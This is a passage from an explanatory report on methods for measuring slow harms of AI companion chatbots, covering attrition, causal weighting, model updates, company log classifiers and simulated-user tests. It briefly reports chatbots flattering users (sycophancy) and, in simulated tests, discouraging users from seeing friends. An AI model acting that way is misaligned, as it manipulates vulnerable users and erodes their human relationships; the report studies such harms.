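0.10 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.03 SD.

If companion use instead made people 0.10 SD less lonely, the gap would shrink by the same amount. The gap therefore depends on who uses companions as well as on whom they affect most. There is reasonable evidence that lonely people and people with small social networks use chatbots more for company, but much weaker evidence that each hour of use does them more harm than it does other users.

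Isolated people may even gain the most. According to the *social compensation* hypothesis, people who lack human contact can get some of what they are missing elsewhere. Chatbots should also displace the least human contact for them, at least at first, because they have so little of it. The higher well-being of isolated heavy users on Character.AI fits this idea, though people who feel better may just enjoy chatbots more.

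Both sides could be right at different times. In the first month, a chatbot might give isolated people more relief than it gives others, but over two years it might remove the discomfort that would have led them to join a choir or an evening class. A short trial would show them benefiting more than other people, and a long one might show the opposite. To test this, researchers would have to measure people's social ties before they start using a companion, then see whether the more isolated users go from benefiting more than others to benefiting less.

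### What is missing for teenagers

Most of the evidence on chatbots comes from adults, but teenagers use them for company too. Gong (2025), in *Rise of AI Companions Raises Concerns*, cites a Common Sense Media study in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 33% used one for social interaction and relationships. These figures aren't comparable with those from the adult surveys, which asked different questions. Vasiliu cites a study of AI dependence that followed Chinese adolescents, but only for a semester, and dependence on AI can include relying on it for homework.

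The results for adults may not apply to teenagers. Suh and colleagues' study linked older age to more problematic use, but only three of its 114 participants were under 26, so it is weak evidence that teenagers have fewer problems than their parents. Teenagers are still learning how to make friends, settle quarrels and cope with rejection. If using a chatbot gave them less practice, the effect might appear years later, in their adult relationships. But a chatbot could also help a shy 14-year-old rehearse those situations. No trial or panel described here has followed teenage companion users long enough to measure either effect.

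Teenagers change quickly whether or not they use a chatbot. In the Chinese school cohort, average self-control fell from 43.0 to 41.9 points in one year on a scale from 13 to 65, and weekly playing time rose from 3.4 to 5.0 hours. Researchers who followed only teenage chatbot users might attribute changes like these to the chatbot, so they would need a comparison group of the same age. The cohort also shows that such a study is feasible. Pupils filled in anonymous questionnaires in class, parents could opt out, and Yu and colleagues matched 1,878 of the 2,238 pupils a year later using a code that each pupil made from family details.

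Restrictions on teenagers' chatbot use offer another way to study this group. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) reports that Character.AI capped use by under-18s at two hours a day, banned open-ended chats for them and began phasing out their access. This followed a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide. Researchers could compare users just under 18, who lost their companions, with users just over 18, who kept them. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, although some younger users will have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot. The comparison would measure the effect of stopping, including any grief, and would need surveys from before the restrictions began.

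## What distorts a study that lasts months or years?

A study of slow effects has to run for months or years. In that time, participants stop answering, some users give up the chatbot, loneliness and chatbot use influence each other, and the company changes the product. Researchers have a remedy for each problem, but every remedy depends on an assumption they can't fully check.

### When participants don't come back

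The year-long study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues kept 37.1% of its participants, while the Quinte gambling cohort kept 93.9% over five years. Most of this gap comes from participants the researchers could not reach, rather than participants who were unwilling to answer. A year after the first survey, 59.5% of the Character.AI users were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Participants were anonymous, in line with Prolific's rules, so the researchers had no phone numbers or addresses for them. Of the roughly 480 people still active, 439 (about 92%) answered.

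Only 21.3% of the people approached for the Quinte study joined it. Konkolÿ Thege and colleagues found that participants who missed at least one of the five surveys reported problems with video games and exercise slightly more often than those who completed them all.

Attrition distorts results when the people who leave differ from those who stay. Among the Character.AI users, each extra standard deviation (SD) of well-being at the start lowered the odds of returning by 27%, and each extra SD of intensity of use lowered them by 37%. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 on a seven-point scale among all 1,182 people in the first survey to 4.41 among the 439 in the second. Some of this steep drop in the average must come from happier people leaving.

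Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users get worse over a year. If 25% of them and 40% of the others answer the second survey, it will include 50 people who got worse and 320 who didn't. The researchers would find that 13.5% got worse, when the true figure is 20%.

*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by counting each person who returns as several people. Someone with a 20% chance of returning gets a weight of 1/0.20, or 5, and so also represents four similar people who left. Researchers estimate these chances from the first survey, using measures such as intensity of use, which in this example might predict both worsening and dropping out.

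| Use at the start | Users | Got worse | Returned | Returned and got worse | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 320 | 160 | 64 | 32 | 5 |
| Light | 680 | 40 | 306 | 18 | 2.22 |

The weighted number of people who got worse is 32 × 5 + 18 × 2.22, or 200, which is correct. The weighting works because, among people with the same starting use, those who got worse were as likely to return as anyone else. If worsening had made people drop out regardless of their starting use, everyone would have a weight of about 2.7 and weighting would leave the estimate at 13.5%.

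The *Heckman correction* tries to deal with reasons for leaving that nobody measured. It uses one equation to predict who returns and another to predict the outcome, and allows their unexplained parts to be correlated. Among people who return, the average outcome is then

usual prediction + ρ × σ × λ,

where ρ is that correlation, σ is the SD of the unexplained part of the outcome, and λ, the *inverse Mills ratio*, is larger for people who seemed unlikely to return. It is 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance and 1.75 for someone with a 10% chance. With a ρ of 0.3, people in the second group who returned anyway would score about 0.53σ higher than similar people in general, and the model subtracts that excess. Zhang and colleagues estimated correlations of 0.29 to 0.37 in their models of later chatbot use, so the people who returned probably used chatbots more than similar people who didn't.

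This correction assumes that the unexplained parts follow bell curves. It also works poorly without a variable that affects whether people return but doesn't directly affect the outcome. Zhang and colleagues had a good candidate in the number of tasks each person had previously completed on Prolific, since each extra SD doubled the odds of returning. But people who do thousands of paid surveys may be short of money or spend a lot of time at home, and either could affect their well-being.

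Without assumptions about the 630 users who left, the researchers in the example could say only that between 5% and 68% of all users had worsened. They could learn more by choosing 100 of the 630 at random and trying harder to reach them, with phone calls and higher pay. About 24 of the 100 would have worsened, which would show that the 13.5% figure was too low.

### When users quit the chatbot

People can also stay in a study but stop using the product. Some quit because the chatbot harmed them and others because they feel better and no longer need it, so studying only current users can make the chatbot's effects look better or worse than they are.

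Surveying only current users can hide both harm and benefit. Suppose a companion app harms 200 of its 1,000 new users, and 150 of those and 350 of the others quit within a year. Of the 500 who remain, 50 (10%) were harmed, half the rate among all new users. Now suppose another app attracts 400 lonely people and helps half of them recover. If 180 of the 200 who recover leave, along with 40 of the 200 who don't, a survey of the remaining users would find 89% still lonely. The app would look useless or harmful even though it had helped half of its lonely users.

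The Character.AI sample was already filtered in this way, because participants needed to have used the service for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Anyone who quit after a week, whether because they hated it or because they got what they needed, was ineligible. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting people when they open an account and continuing to survey them after they quit. They should ask when and why people stopped, and what they use instead.

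In a randomised trial, intention-to-treat analysis avoids the same problem. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app called Flourish among students, used it and found a small benefit for loneliness over time (p = 0.038). Analysing only the enthusiastic users would have biased the comparison, because nobody can identify the students in the other group who would have become enthusiasts.

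Zhang and colleagues kept the 108 participants who had quit and coded their later use as zero. They describe these people in one place as having stopped using Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. If these participants had only stopped using Character.AI, anyone who had moved to ChatGPT for company would have been wrongly coded as zero.

Quitters also got zeros on measures other than time. The intensity scale includes whether people would be sorry to lose chatbots, and someone who quit because the habit was taking over might be very sorry. The lowest possible answer on the self-disclosure questions is 1, so a zero places quitters below even the most guarded continuing user. If the zeros and the answers are on the same scale, about two-thirds of the variation in self-disclosure at follow-up comes from the gap between quitters and continuing users. Dropping the quitters made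 little difference here, but it again limits the analysis to people who kept using chatbots. Recording whether and when people quit, separately from the other measures, would avoid having to invent a score for them.

### When loneliness is both a cause and a result

If loneliness and chatbot use affect each other over several months, ordinary statistical adjustment no longer works. VanderWeele (2023), in *Time-Varying Exposures and Marginal Structural Models*, explains that two rules conflict. Researchers should adjust for a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, but not for a step through which the exposure affects the outcome. Loneliness halfway through a year of companion use can be both, because earlier use may have changed it and it may in turn influence both later use and the outcome.

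A two-period example shows the conflict. Suppose that 2,000 people start using a chatbot in January, and half of them use it heavily until June for reasons unrelated to loneliness. In June, 50% of the heavy users are lonely, compared with 25% of the light users, and heavy use caused the difference. From July to December, 80% of the people who were lonely in June use the chatbot heavily, compared with 20% of the others, but this later use has no effect on anyone. In December, those who were lonely in June score 3.0 on the loneliness scale and everyone else scores 2.0. Early heavy use therefore raised the early heavy users' average December score by 0.25 points.

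| Use from January to June | Use from July to December | Average loneliness in December | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Light | Heavy | 2.57 | 2.25 |
| Heavy | Light | 2.20 | 2.50 |
| Heavy | Heavy | 2.80 | 2.50 |

In the unweighted averages, later heavy use seems to raise loneliness by 0.5 to 0.6 points, because lonely people chose it. Adjusting for loneliness in June removes this false effect but also removes the real effect of early use. Everyone who was lonely in June scores 3.0 in December whether their early use was heavy or light, so early use appears harmless.

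The weighted averages in the last column come from a *marginal structural model*, which describes what would happen if everyone had a given pattern of use:

average loneliness = k + g₁ × early use + g₂ × later use.

To estimate it, researchers weight each person by

1 / (chance of their early use × chance of their later use, given their early use and loneliness in June).

*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) describes this weighting as making copies of people. In the example, the chance of early use is the same for everyone and can be ignored. Only 20% of people who were lonely in June used the chatbot lightly afterwards, so each of them counts as five people. The other 80% used it heavily, and each counts as 1.25. Among the copies, people who were lonely in June are no more likely than others to be heavy users later, so the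 comparison needs no further adjustment for loneliness in June. The model then gives the correct answers, g₁ = 0.25 and g₂ = 0.

Choosing the wrong method can reverse a conclusion. In *Estimating the causal effect of HAART in the Swiss HIV cohort study*, Sterne gives an example in which treated patients died at 3.6 times the rate of untreated ones. Ordinary adjustment for health at the start reduced the ratio to 2.3, and a marginal structural model reduced it to 0.7, so the treatment now seemed to prevent deaths. Doctors tend to treat patients whose health is getting worse, much as people may turn to a chatbot when they are getting lonelier. In *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000) warn that the Cox model can fail in the same way when it includes covariates that change over time. The gambling study that adjusted for the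 number of games people played at each survey may have this problem.

The weights adjust only for confounders that researchers have measured, so a breakup nobody asked about could still bias the estimates. *Estimating the effects of hypothetical loneliness interventions on memory function* points out that an earlier study linking persistent loneliness to worse memory had left out health habits and other illnesses that changed over time. Its own analysis, also of older Americans, used a different method and found no evidence that reducing loneliness would protect memory over 12 years.

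Every kind of person must also have some chance of each level of use. If all the lonely people used the chatbot heavily, there would be no lonely light users to weight. If only 1% of lonely people used it lightly, each of them would count as 100 people, and a few individuals could determine the result. Researchers often cap the largest weights, which introduces some bias.

Marginal structural models suit cumulative effects because the exposure can be a plain or weighted total of past use. VanderWeele applied one to loneliness and depression in 228 older adults in Chicago, surveyed every year. Scoring 10 points lower on a 20-to-80 loneliness scale in both the third and fourth years predicted a depression score about 6 points lower, out of 57, in the fifth. Loneliness two years earlier had an effect even with the previous year's loneliness held fixed, but loneliness three years earlier had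 no clear effect. The sample was small, but the same analysis could test whether companion use two years ago still has an effect today.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't have used this method to separate early from later use, because they had no survey in between. Folk and Dunn's four surveys would allow it. The weights can also correct for attrition, as they did in *Effect Estimate of Time-varying Social Support and Trust*, a study of Japanese mothers.

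### When the chatbot changes during the study

Chatbots have grown warmer over the years, but they can also change overnight. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests. Two people who talked to ChatGPT every night that autumn could have been talking to different models. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) compared the switch to "meeting a new person".

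A new model can also change how people use a product. According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to increase in May 2024, shortly after the release of GPT-4o. The model's voice and manner may have encouraged this, but other changes that spring may have as well.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 that disrupted people's relationships with a chatbot. Eleven removed a service, character or model altogether. Others replaced the underlying model, restricted what people could talk about or limited how much they could chat. Chai, a companion app, tested hiding all but the last 14 days of conversation. Researchers who survey users soon after such a change might mistake a temporary shock for a slow effect of companion use.

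The basic remedy is *version logging*, or recording the model, memory settings and character behind each conversation, with dates, so that researchers can compare people by what they actually used. The version label can miss important changes, because companies can alter a model's instructions or safety filters without renaming it. Outside researchers often lack even the label. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine whether Character.AI had changed its models or rules during their study.

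When researchers have reliable dates for a change to a chatbot, they can treat it as a *natural experiment*, an event that alters people's exposure for reasons unrelated to how they are doing. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, Replika removed erotic role play without warning. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts on Replika forums from that January and February. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and their share of all posts rose by 11 percentage points. That share had fallen by 1 point in the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by 4 points after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023.

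Those comparisons make it very likely that the removal caused the reaction. They are weaker evidence of how much each user suffered, because daily posts roughly quadrupled, and angry people may have joined in while contented ones stayed quiet. Following the same people before and after the removal would settle this.

Do and colleagues studied 19 of their 30 events with an *interrupted time series*. They estimated the trend in Reddit posts for 90 days before each change, then measured any sudden jump and any change in the trend over the next 14 days:

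outcome = starting level + trend × time + jump + change in trend × days since the event.

The full model also used posts from forums about films, mental health and Alexa to control for events that affected everyone. For an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety jumped by 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress jumped by 6%. Suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, although its 95% interval just includes zero. Loneliness did not clearly jump on average, but it rose more when a change cut off part of the relationship or when the company offered no help, such as a way to export conversations.

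These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical update, since most changes qualified for the list only if users had complained. The 14-day window also provides little evidence about lasting harm. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), which treated the switch to GPT-5 as a natural experiment, covered only the first 48 hours. The company gave no adequate notice in 20 of the 30 cases, so researchers could have surveyed users beforehand only if a panel was already running.

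A *staggered rollout* offers a better comparison. If a company gives a new memory feature to a random tenth of its users each month, those still waiting show what would have happened without it. Outside researchers who don't know when each user received the feature have only an approximate starting date. Do and colleagues report this difficulty. The method assumes that the order of the rollout is unrelated to how users are changing, and that people still waiting don't react to news of the feature. The comparison lasts only while some users are still waiting, so a rollout that finishes in two weeks can't measure effects after a year.

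When game consoles were scarce in Japan, shops sold them by lottery, which made access random outside a laboratory. *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020-2022* (Egami et al., 2024) used these lotteries to analyse 97,602 survey responses and found that owning a console improved well-being. One researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre objected that the study doesn't address earlier gaming habits or long-term effects. Researchers could use the same method with a new companion app if it admitted people from a waiting list at random.

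In March 2023, Replika reversed course and let people who had joined before 1 February return to the old version. People who joined in the few days before that date were probably very similar to those who joined in the few days after, but only the first group could get their old companion back. Comparing the two groups a year later could also show whether restoring a companion has lasting effects, if enough people joined in those few days.

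### Fixing the choices in advance

Researchers can handle each of these problems in more than one way. Two ways to correct for attrition, two ways to treat people who quit, two definitions of companion use and three half-lives for past exposure would allow 24 analyses of the same data. Zhang and colleagues reported p-values of 0.025, 0.037 and 0.048 for three of their main indirect links with well-being. They tested several alternatives and got similar results, but p-values this close to 0.05 could easily rise above it under another reasonable choice.

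*Preregistration* limits this freedom. Before seeing the results, researchers publish a dated plan that names the main outcome, the measure of exposure and the rules for missing data. De Freitas and colleagues preregistered a survey of 120 Replika users, who expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app or car but less than a pet. Readers could check whether the analysis followed the plan. The changed conclusions of the four-week ChatGPT trial show why this check matters.

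A plan for a year-long study also has to allow for surprises. It could state that if the model changes within two weeks of a survey, the researchers will report the results with and without the affected answers. For unforeseen events, such as the app shutting down, they can publish a dated amendment before they look at the outcomes. They can also test their code on data with the loneliness scores shuffled among participants, to settle the details of the analysis before they can know which choice gives the more striking result.

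## How could developers and outside researchers track slow harms?

Chatbot companies already have dated conversations, model versions and a way to contact users, which is much of what a long study needs. OpenAI and Anthropic have published analyses of their own logs that show how much a company can learn without anyone reading the conversations. Neither company has shown whether its users' lives got better or worse over a year.

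### Three months of heavy ChatGPT users

The most detailed company study is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers built 25 classifiers, each a written question that a language model answers about a conversation. Five broad classifiers check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and self-esteem issues. If one of them detects a match, narrower classifiers check for specific signs, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. OpenAI ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and kept only the labels.

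The study followed "power users", people who ranked among the top 1,000 users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day of the study, which began in late 2024. About 6,000 of them spoke mostly English. Most of these users triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, but the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

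The researchers fitted a straight line for each user with at least 14 days of use, showing how the daily share of their conversations that triggered a classifier changed over time. The trend was flat or falling for most users and rising for a small group. This method is similar to fitting a growth curve, but it uses logs instead of questionnaires.

The lines are less informative than they look. People entered the group on an exceptionally busy day, which may also have been unusually emotional, so some decline was likely anyway (regression to the mean). The rising lines could partly be noise. Suppose someone has one conversation a day for 14 days, each with a constant 10% chance of triggering a classifier. The fitted line would typically rise or fall by about 26 percentage points from the first day to the last, so many people with unchanged habits would seem to show a steep trend.

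The paper acknowledges that its data don't show whether the chatbot or events in users' lives caused the real increases. It also has little data on users' well-being. OpenAI surveyed users once, in November 2024, through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones. Only about 400 of the 4,076 respondents could be matched to enough English conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the labels are meaningful, but considering a chatbot a friend isn't a harm.

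Longer conversations can also distort the labels. In the same paper's four-week trial, classifiers judged each message, and one flagged message was enough to label the whole conversation. If a classifier flags one message in 1,000 by mistake, a conversation of 10 messages has a 1% chance of a false label and one of 200 messages has an 18% chance. A user whose conversations only grew longer would therefore seem to be growing more emotional. The researchers added an analysis that adjusts for this bias.

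### What companies count now

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, so the same share would now be about 1.35 million people.

A weekly share doesn't show how long the attachment lasts. If the same people show signs of attachment every week, 0.15% of users are affected over a year, which would suggest a small group with a lasting problem. If different people show them each week, the figure is 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%, which would suggest a common phase that passes. OpenAI could distinguish the two cases by reporting how many of the people it flags in one week are flagged again one, three and six months later.

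OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. An updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 97.6% of difficult test conversations, up from 50.7% for the version from two months earlier, according to OpenAI's addendum on sensitive conversations. The test scores the chatbot's replies, so it can't show whether users came to rely on the chatbot less. Replies can also be hard to judge. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate replies in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

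Since May 2026, ChatGPT has been able to carry some warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that a model writes about earlier risks and keeps for a limited time. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not dependence or withdrawal from friends. The technique could probably be adapted to problems that develop more slowly, though a company would have to keep the notes for much longer, which would intrude more on users' privacy.

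*Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's largest study, analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to find ones that might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic's summary reports severe signs of attachment in about one conversation in 1,200 and of dependence in about one in 2,500. Anthropic also says that snapshots can't confirm harm, and that its safeguards mostly assess single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

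The study gives a good reason not to rely on users' ratings as an early warning. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. When they appeared to have acted on the chatbot's value judgements or sent messages it had drafted, approval fell below the usual level, and some wrote that they regretted it. But users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs continued to approve.

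Potentially distorting conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a while, so the data for this trend come only from conversations that users chose to rate. The trend could reflect a change in who gives ratings or what they rate.

Anthropic notes that its earlier study of emotional conversations left out extreme usage patterns, but very heavy users are the most important group to include when studying slow harm. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that companionship and role play together made up 0.5% of the conversations in that study. Character.AI and Replika have a much larger share of companion users, but neither appears to have published anything comparable.

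Monitoring can lead to changes in the product. Anthropic studied a million conversations from March and April 2026, identified situations in which Claude tended to flatter people who asked for personal guidance, and used them to create training examples. The next model was sycophantic about half as often when people asked about relationships. This was probably worth doing, given that a sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral one did in the three-week trial. However, Anthropic didn't measure whether users benefited.

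Companies also learn from complaints. The journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of the first signs of trouble at OpenAI, in March 2025, was a flood of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Emails like these can reveal a problem that nobody built a classifier for, but they can't show how common it is.

### What gambling companies do with account data

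Online gambling companies have tracked individual customers for much longer. Britain's Gambling Commission requires them to watch for signs of harm such as rising spending, long sessions and changes in behaviour, to act on those signs, and to check whether the action worked. A company may message or phone the customer, or limit the account.

Many of these systems are trained to predict which customers will ban themselves from gambling, a convenient measure because the bans appear in the company's records. But many people with gambling problems never ban themselves, and some people without serious problems do. A chatbot company that trained a classifier on deleted accounts would have the same difficulty, since people also delete accounts they no longer need.

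Spending limits identify harmed gamblers with limited accuracy, even when researchers ask people directly about harm. Of the Tasmanian gamblers above the limit that Dowling and colleagues derived, only about 12% reported harm. Measures based on chatbot logs will probably be less accurate, because the logs contain nothing as closely tied to harm as a lost deposit.

Companies can also easily overestimate the benefit of contacting people. A company that phones customers after their worst month will usually see them spend less the next month, whether or not the call helped. Customers may also take their money to another website. To test whether a message works, a company would have to send it to a random half of the flagged customers and track both halves, preferably across several companies. The same applies to ChatGPT's reminders to take a break during long sessions. Shorter sessions afterwards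 would be a good sign only if users didn't continue on another app.

### Fifty-seven thousand flags

Suppose a chatbot has one million users and 1% of them have lost control of their use. A classifier detects 80% of the affected users (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the others (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Not affected | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
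| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8,000 of the 57,500 flagged users, or 14%, are affected. The percentage is lower for rarer conditions. If 0.15% of users were affected, which is OpenAI's estimate for heightened attachment, only about 2% of the flags would be correct. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease.

Locking the accounts of everyone flagged would therefore punish six unaffected people for every affected one, and some of the six may be getting real comfort from the chatbot. If the company instead invited all 57,500 to take a questionnaire with the same accuracy and everyone answered, 6,400 affected and 2,475 unaffected people would test positive again, so 72% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both might wrongly flag a happy user who talks to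 a character for four hours a day, and many of the most badly affected people would ignore the invitation.

The same classifier is much better at tracking the whole population. Its errors don't have to be rare, as long as researchers know how common they are. The true share of affected users is

(share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

which here gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01, or 1%. If the true share rose to 1.5%, the number of flags would rise from 57,500 to 61,250. Chance would normally change the total by only a few hundred, so the increase would be unmistakable, even though the company still couldn't say which users were affected.

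This method is reliable only if the classifier's error rates stay the same. If specificity slipped from 95% to 94.5%, perhaps because a new model used more affectionate language that the classifier wrongly flagged, the number of flags would rise to 62,450. The formula, still using the old specificity, would estimate that 1.7% of users were affected when the true share was still 1%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures for rare events and that future figures may not be comparable with current ones.

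To guard against this, researchers should interview a random sample of flagged and unflagged users every few months and re-estimate both error rates. The unflagged sample has to be large because only about one in 470 unflagged users is affected. Before switching to a new version of a classifier, researchers should also run the old and new versions on the same conversations.

### A monitoring programme

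Classifiers can show that dependence is becoming more common, but they can't show whether the chatbot is responsible, or whether users see less of their friends. To find out, researchers need a group of people who agree to be followed over time. The sizes below are illustrative.

A company could invite a random selection of people to join a university-run study when they open an account. Participants would answer the first survey before their first conversation, so that the baseline doesn't include any effects of using the chatbot. Volunteers will differ from people who decline, but the company can show how much their usage differs by publishing each group's average, without identifying anyone. In countries where most adults already use chatbots, new users will also be unusual, so a group of long-standing users is worth adding.

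**The programme links surveys to logs.** Participants answer again after 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, and then every year. The surveys cover loneliness, hours with other people, sleep, failed attempts to cut down, and benefits such as new skills or a difficult conversation that went well. The university receives weekly totals from the logs, including minutes, late-night sessions, model version and the share of emotional conversations, but not the text. Suh and colleagues point out that operators can infer both how much people use a chatbot and what they use it for. They suspect that problems follow a drift towards emotional use, which the programme could test. Paying participants $10 per survey would cost at most $1 million for the five surveys in the first year.

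To keep in touch with people who quit, the university needs its own record of participants' email addresses and phone numbers, because deleting an account usually ends the company's contact with a user, and the logs don't show why anyone left.

A study could randomly assign half of the 20,000 participants to get one changed feature, such as a slightly warmer chatbot or a reminder after an hour of continuous use. If half of all participants dropped out, 5,000 would remain in each group. With a correlation of 0.5 between loneliness at the start and a year later, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 SD difference in loneliness between the groups. It could also detect a rise from 2% to about 3% in the share of users who try to cut down and fail. If one user in 1,000 had an emergency each year, each group would have only about five cases, which is too few to compare, so researchers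 would have to look for such rare events in population-wide records.

OpenAI's researchers argue that users should know about any experiment on emotional well-being and opt in, which seems right. Changing a companion that someone already loves is also risky. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes users who grieved after a companion's personality update. Researchers can reduce that risk by assigning each person a version of the companion when they join and not changing it afterward, and by testing only levels of warmth already on the market.

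**Researchers could find a long-term comparison group.** Comparing two versions of a chatbot can't show whether either is better than using none. Zhao and colleagues got people to stop for two weeks, but few would stop for a year. Researchers could instead offer a free subscription to a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users. If 60% of those offered the subscription and 30% of the others started using a chatbot, a true effect of 0.10 SD would appear as a difference of only 0.03 SD between the halves. The study would then need about 11 times as many people as one in which everyone offered the subscription used a chatbot and no one else did. That is expensive, but several companies or a public funder could share the cost.

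**Developers should decide in advance which results will trigger action.** Otherwise, a company can always find a reason to wait for more data. For a randomly assigned feature, the rules could look like this, where positive numbers mean more loneliness.

| Difference in loneliness after a year | Decision |
|---|---|
| At least +0.05 SD, and the 95% interval excludes zero | Withdraw the feature |
| The whole 95% interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05 SD | Treat the effect as negligible |
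| −0.05 SD or lower, and the interval excludes zero | Offer the feature to more people |
| Anything else | Continue the study |

Setting the limit is a value judgement. A change of 0.05 SD is too small for one person to notice but could matter across 100 million users. The company shouldn't choose the limit alone, since a lenient one would protect its revenue. Dependence and sleep should have separate rules, because a feature could improve one and worsen the other.

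Checking the results repeatedly also raises the risk of a false alarm. If researchers test for a difference ten times as the data come in, each time at the usual 5% level, they have about a 19% chance of at least one. Medical trials solve this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks, and an independent committee sees the results first. The same committee could stop the study at once if participants came to serious harm.

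### Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

A year-long study is too slow to help a company decide whether to release a model next month, so developers increasingly test new chatbots with simulated users. These are language models that play people with particular problems and hold long conversations with the chatbot. Developers can run thousands of these conversations overnight without exposing real people to harm.

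OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests with simulated users for updated models released in August. The simulated users adapt to the chatbot's replies and try to draw out bad ones. The score is the share of replies that follow OpenAI's policy.

| Test | Previous model (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

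Only the drop in undesirable replies about self-harm was statistically significant. The share of undesirable replies on emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, which would matter if the increase were real. But when OpenAI tested the new model with actual users, it saw no increase in any of the three areas, and it says it will investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may be more extreme than real ones, or the experiment with real users may have been too small or too short to detect a change in such rare replies.

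Tests with simulated users can reveal that a chatbot starts discouraging someone from seeing friends after, say, 50 conversations, which a test of single replies would miss. But they can't show what a real person would do next, because simulated users don't have real friendships or sleep that could suffer. If designers instruct a simulated user to become lonelier after every flattering reply, its loneliness only reflects their assumption. Real users also get bored, stop using the chatbot for a month, fall in love or switch apps, which a simulation may leave out.

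Researchers could check how far to trust these tests by comparing their predictions with results from the monitoring programme. Before each randomised comparison, they would use the simulated users to predict which version will cause more dependence, and record the prediction. If the predictions were right for eight of ten pairs, the simulations would be useful for choosing what to test on people, but the evidence would still be limited, because random guessing would get at least eight right about 5% of the time.

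The newest tests still focus on chatbots' replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance in tests designed for users under 18. OpenAI trains the model not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. No test before release can measure whether teenagers who use it keep more of their friends.

### Who gets to see the data?

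CDT (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, proposed that AI companies share chat logs with researchers through protected systems. In a *data clean room*, researchers send their analysis to the data and receive only approved results. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to each result, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. For a simple count, the noise typically has a standard deviation of

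√2 / ε,

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, each count would be off by about 14 people. That hardly affects a total of 57,500 flagged users, but it would make a count of 20 isolated teenagers useless. Each new release also uses up some of the protection, so monthly reports over several years need more noise than a single one.

Anthropic tried a form of shared access in spring 2026, which it describes in *Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, 2026). Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and totals. They were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

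In the early Oxford results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warmer. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a similar lift in mood faded over the month. Totals from separate conversations can show the first pattern but not whether the same fading happens among Claude's users, so they are useful but too limited for tracking slow harms.

Each study also drew a new random sample. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that this makes it harder to identify people by combining studies, and that supporting longitudinal research would require the company to reconsider its privacy analysis. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. Users would be much easier to identify in a study that followed the same people for a year, because a sequence of events,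 such as a divorce in March and a new job in June, can identify someone even without a name.

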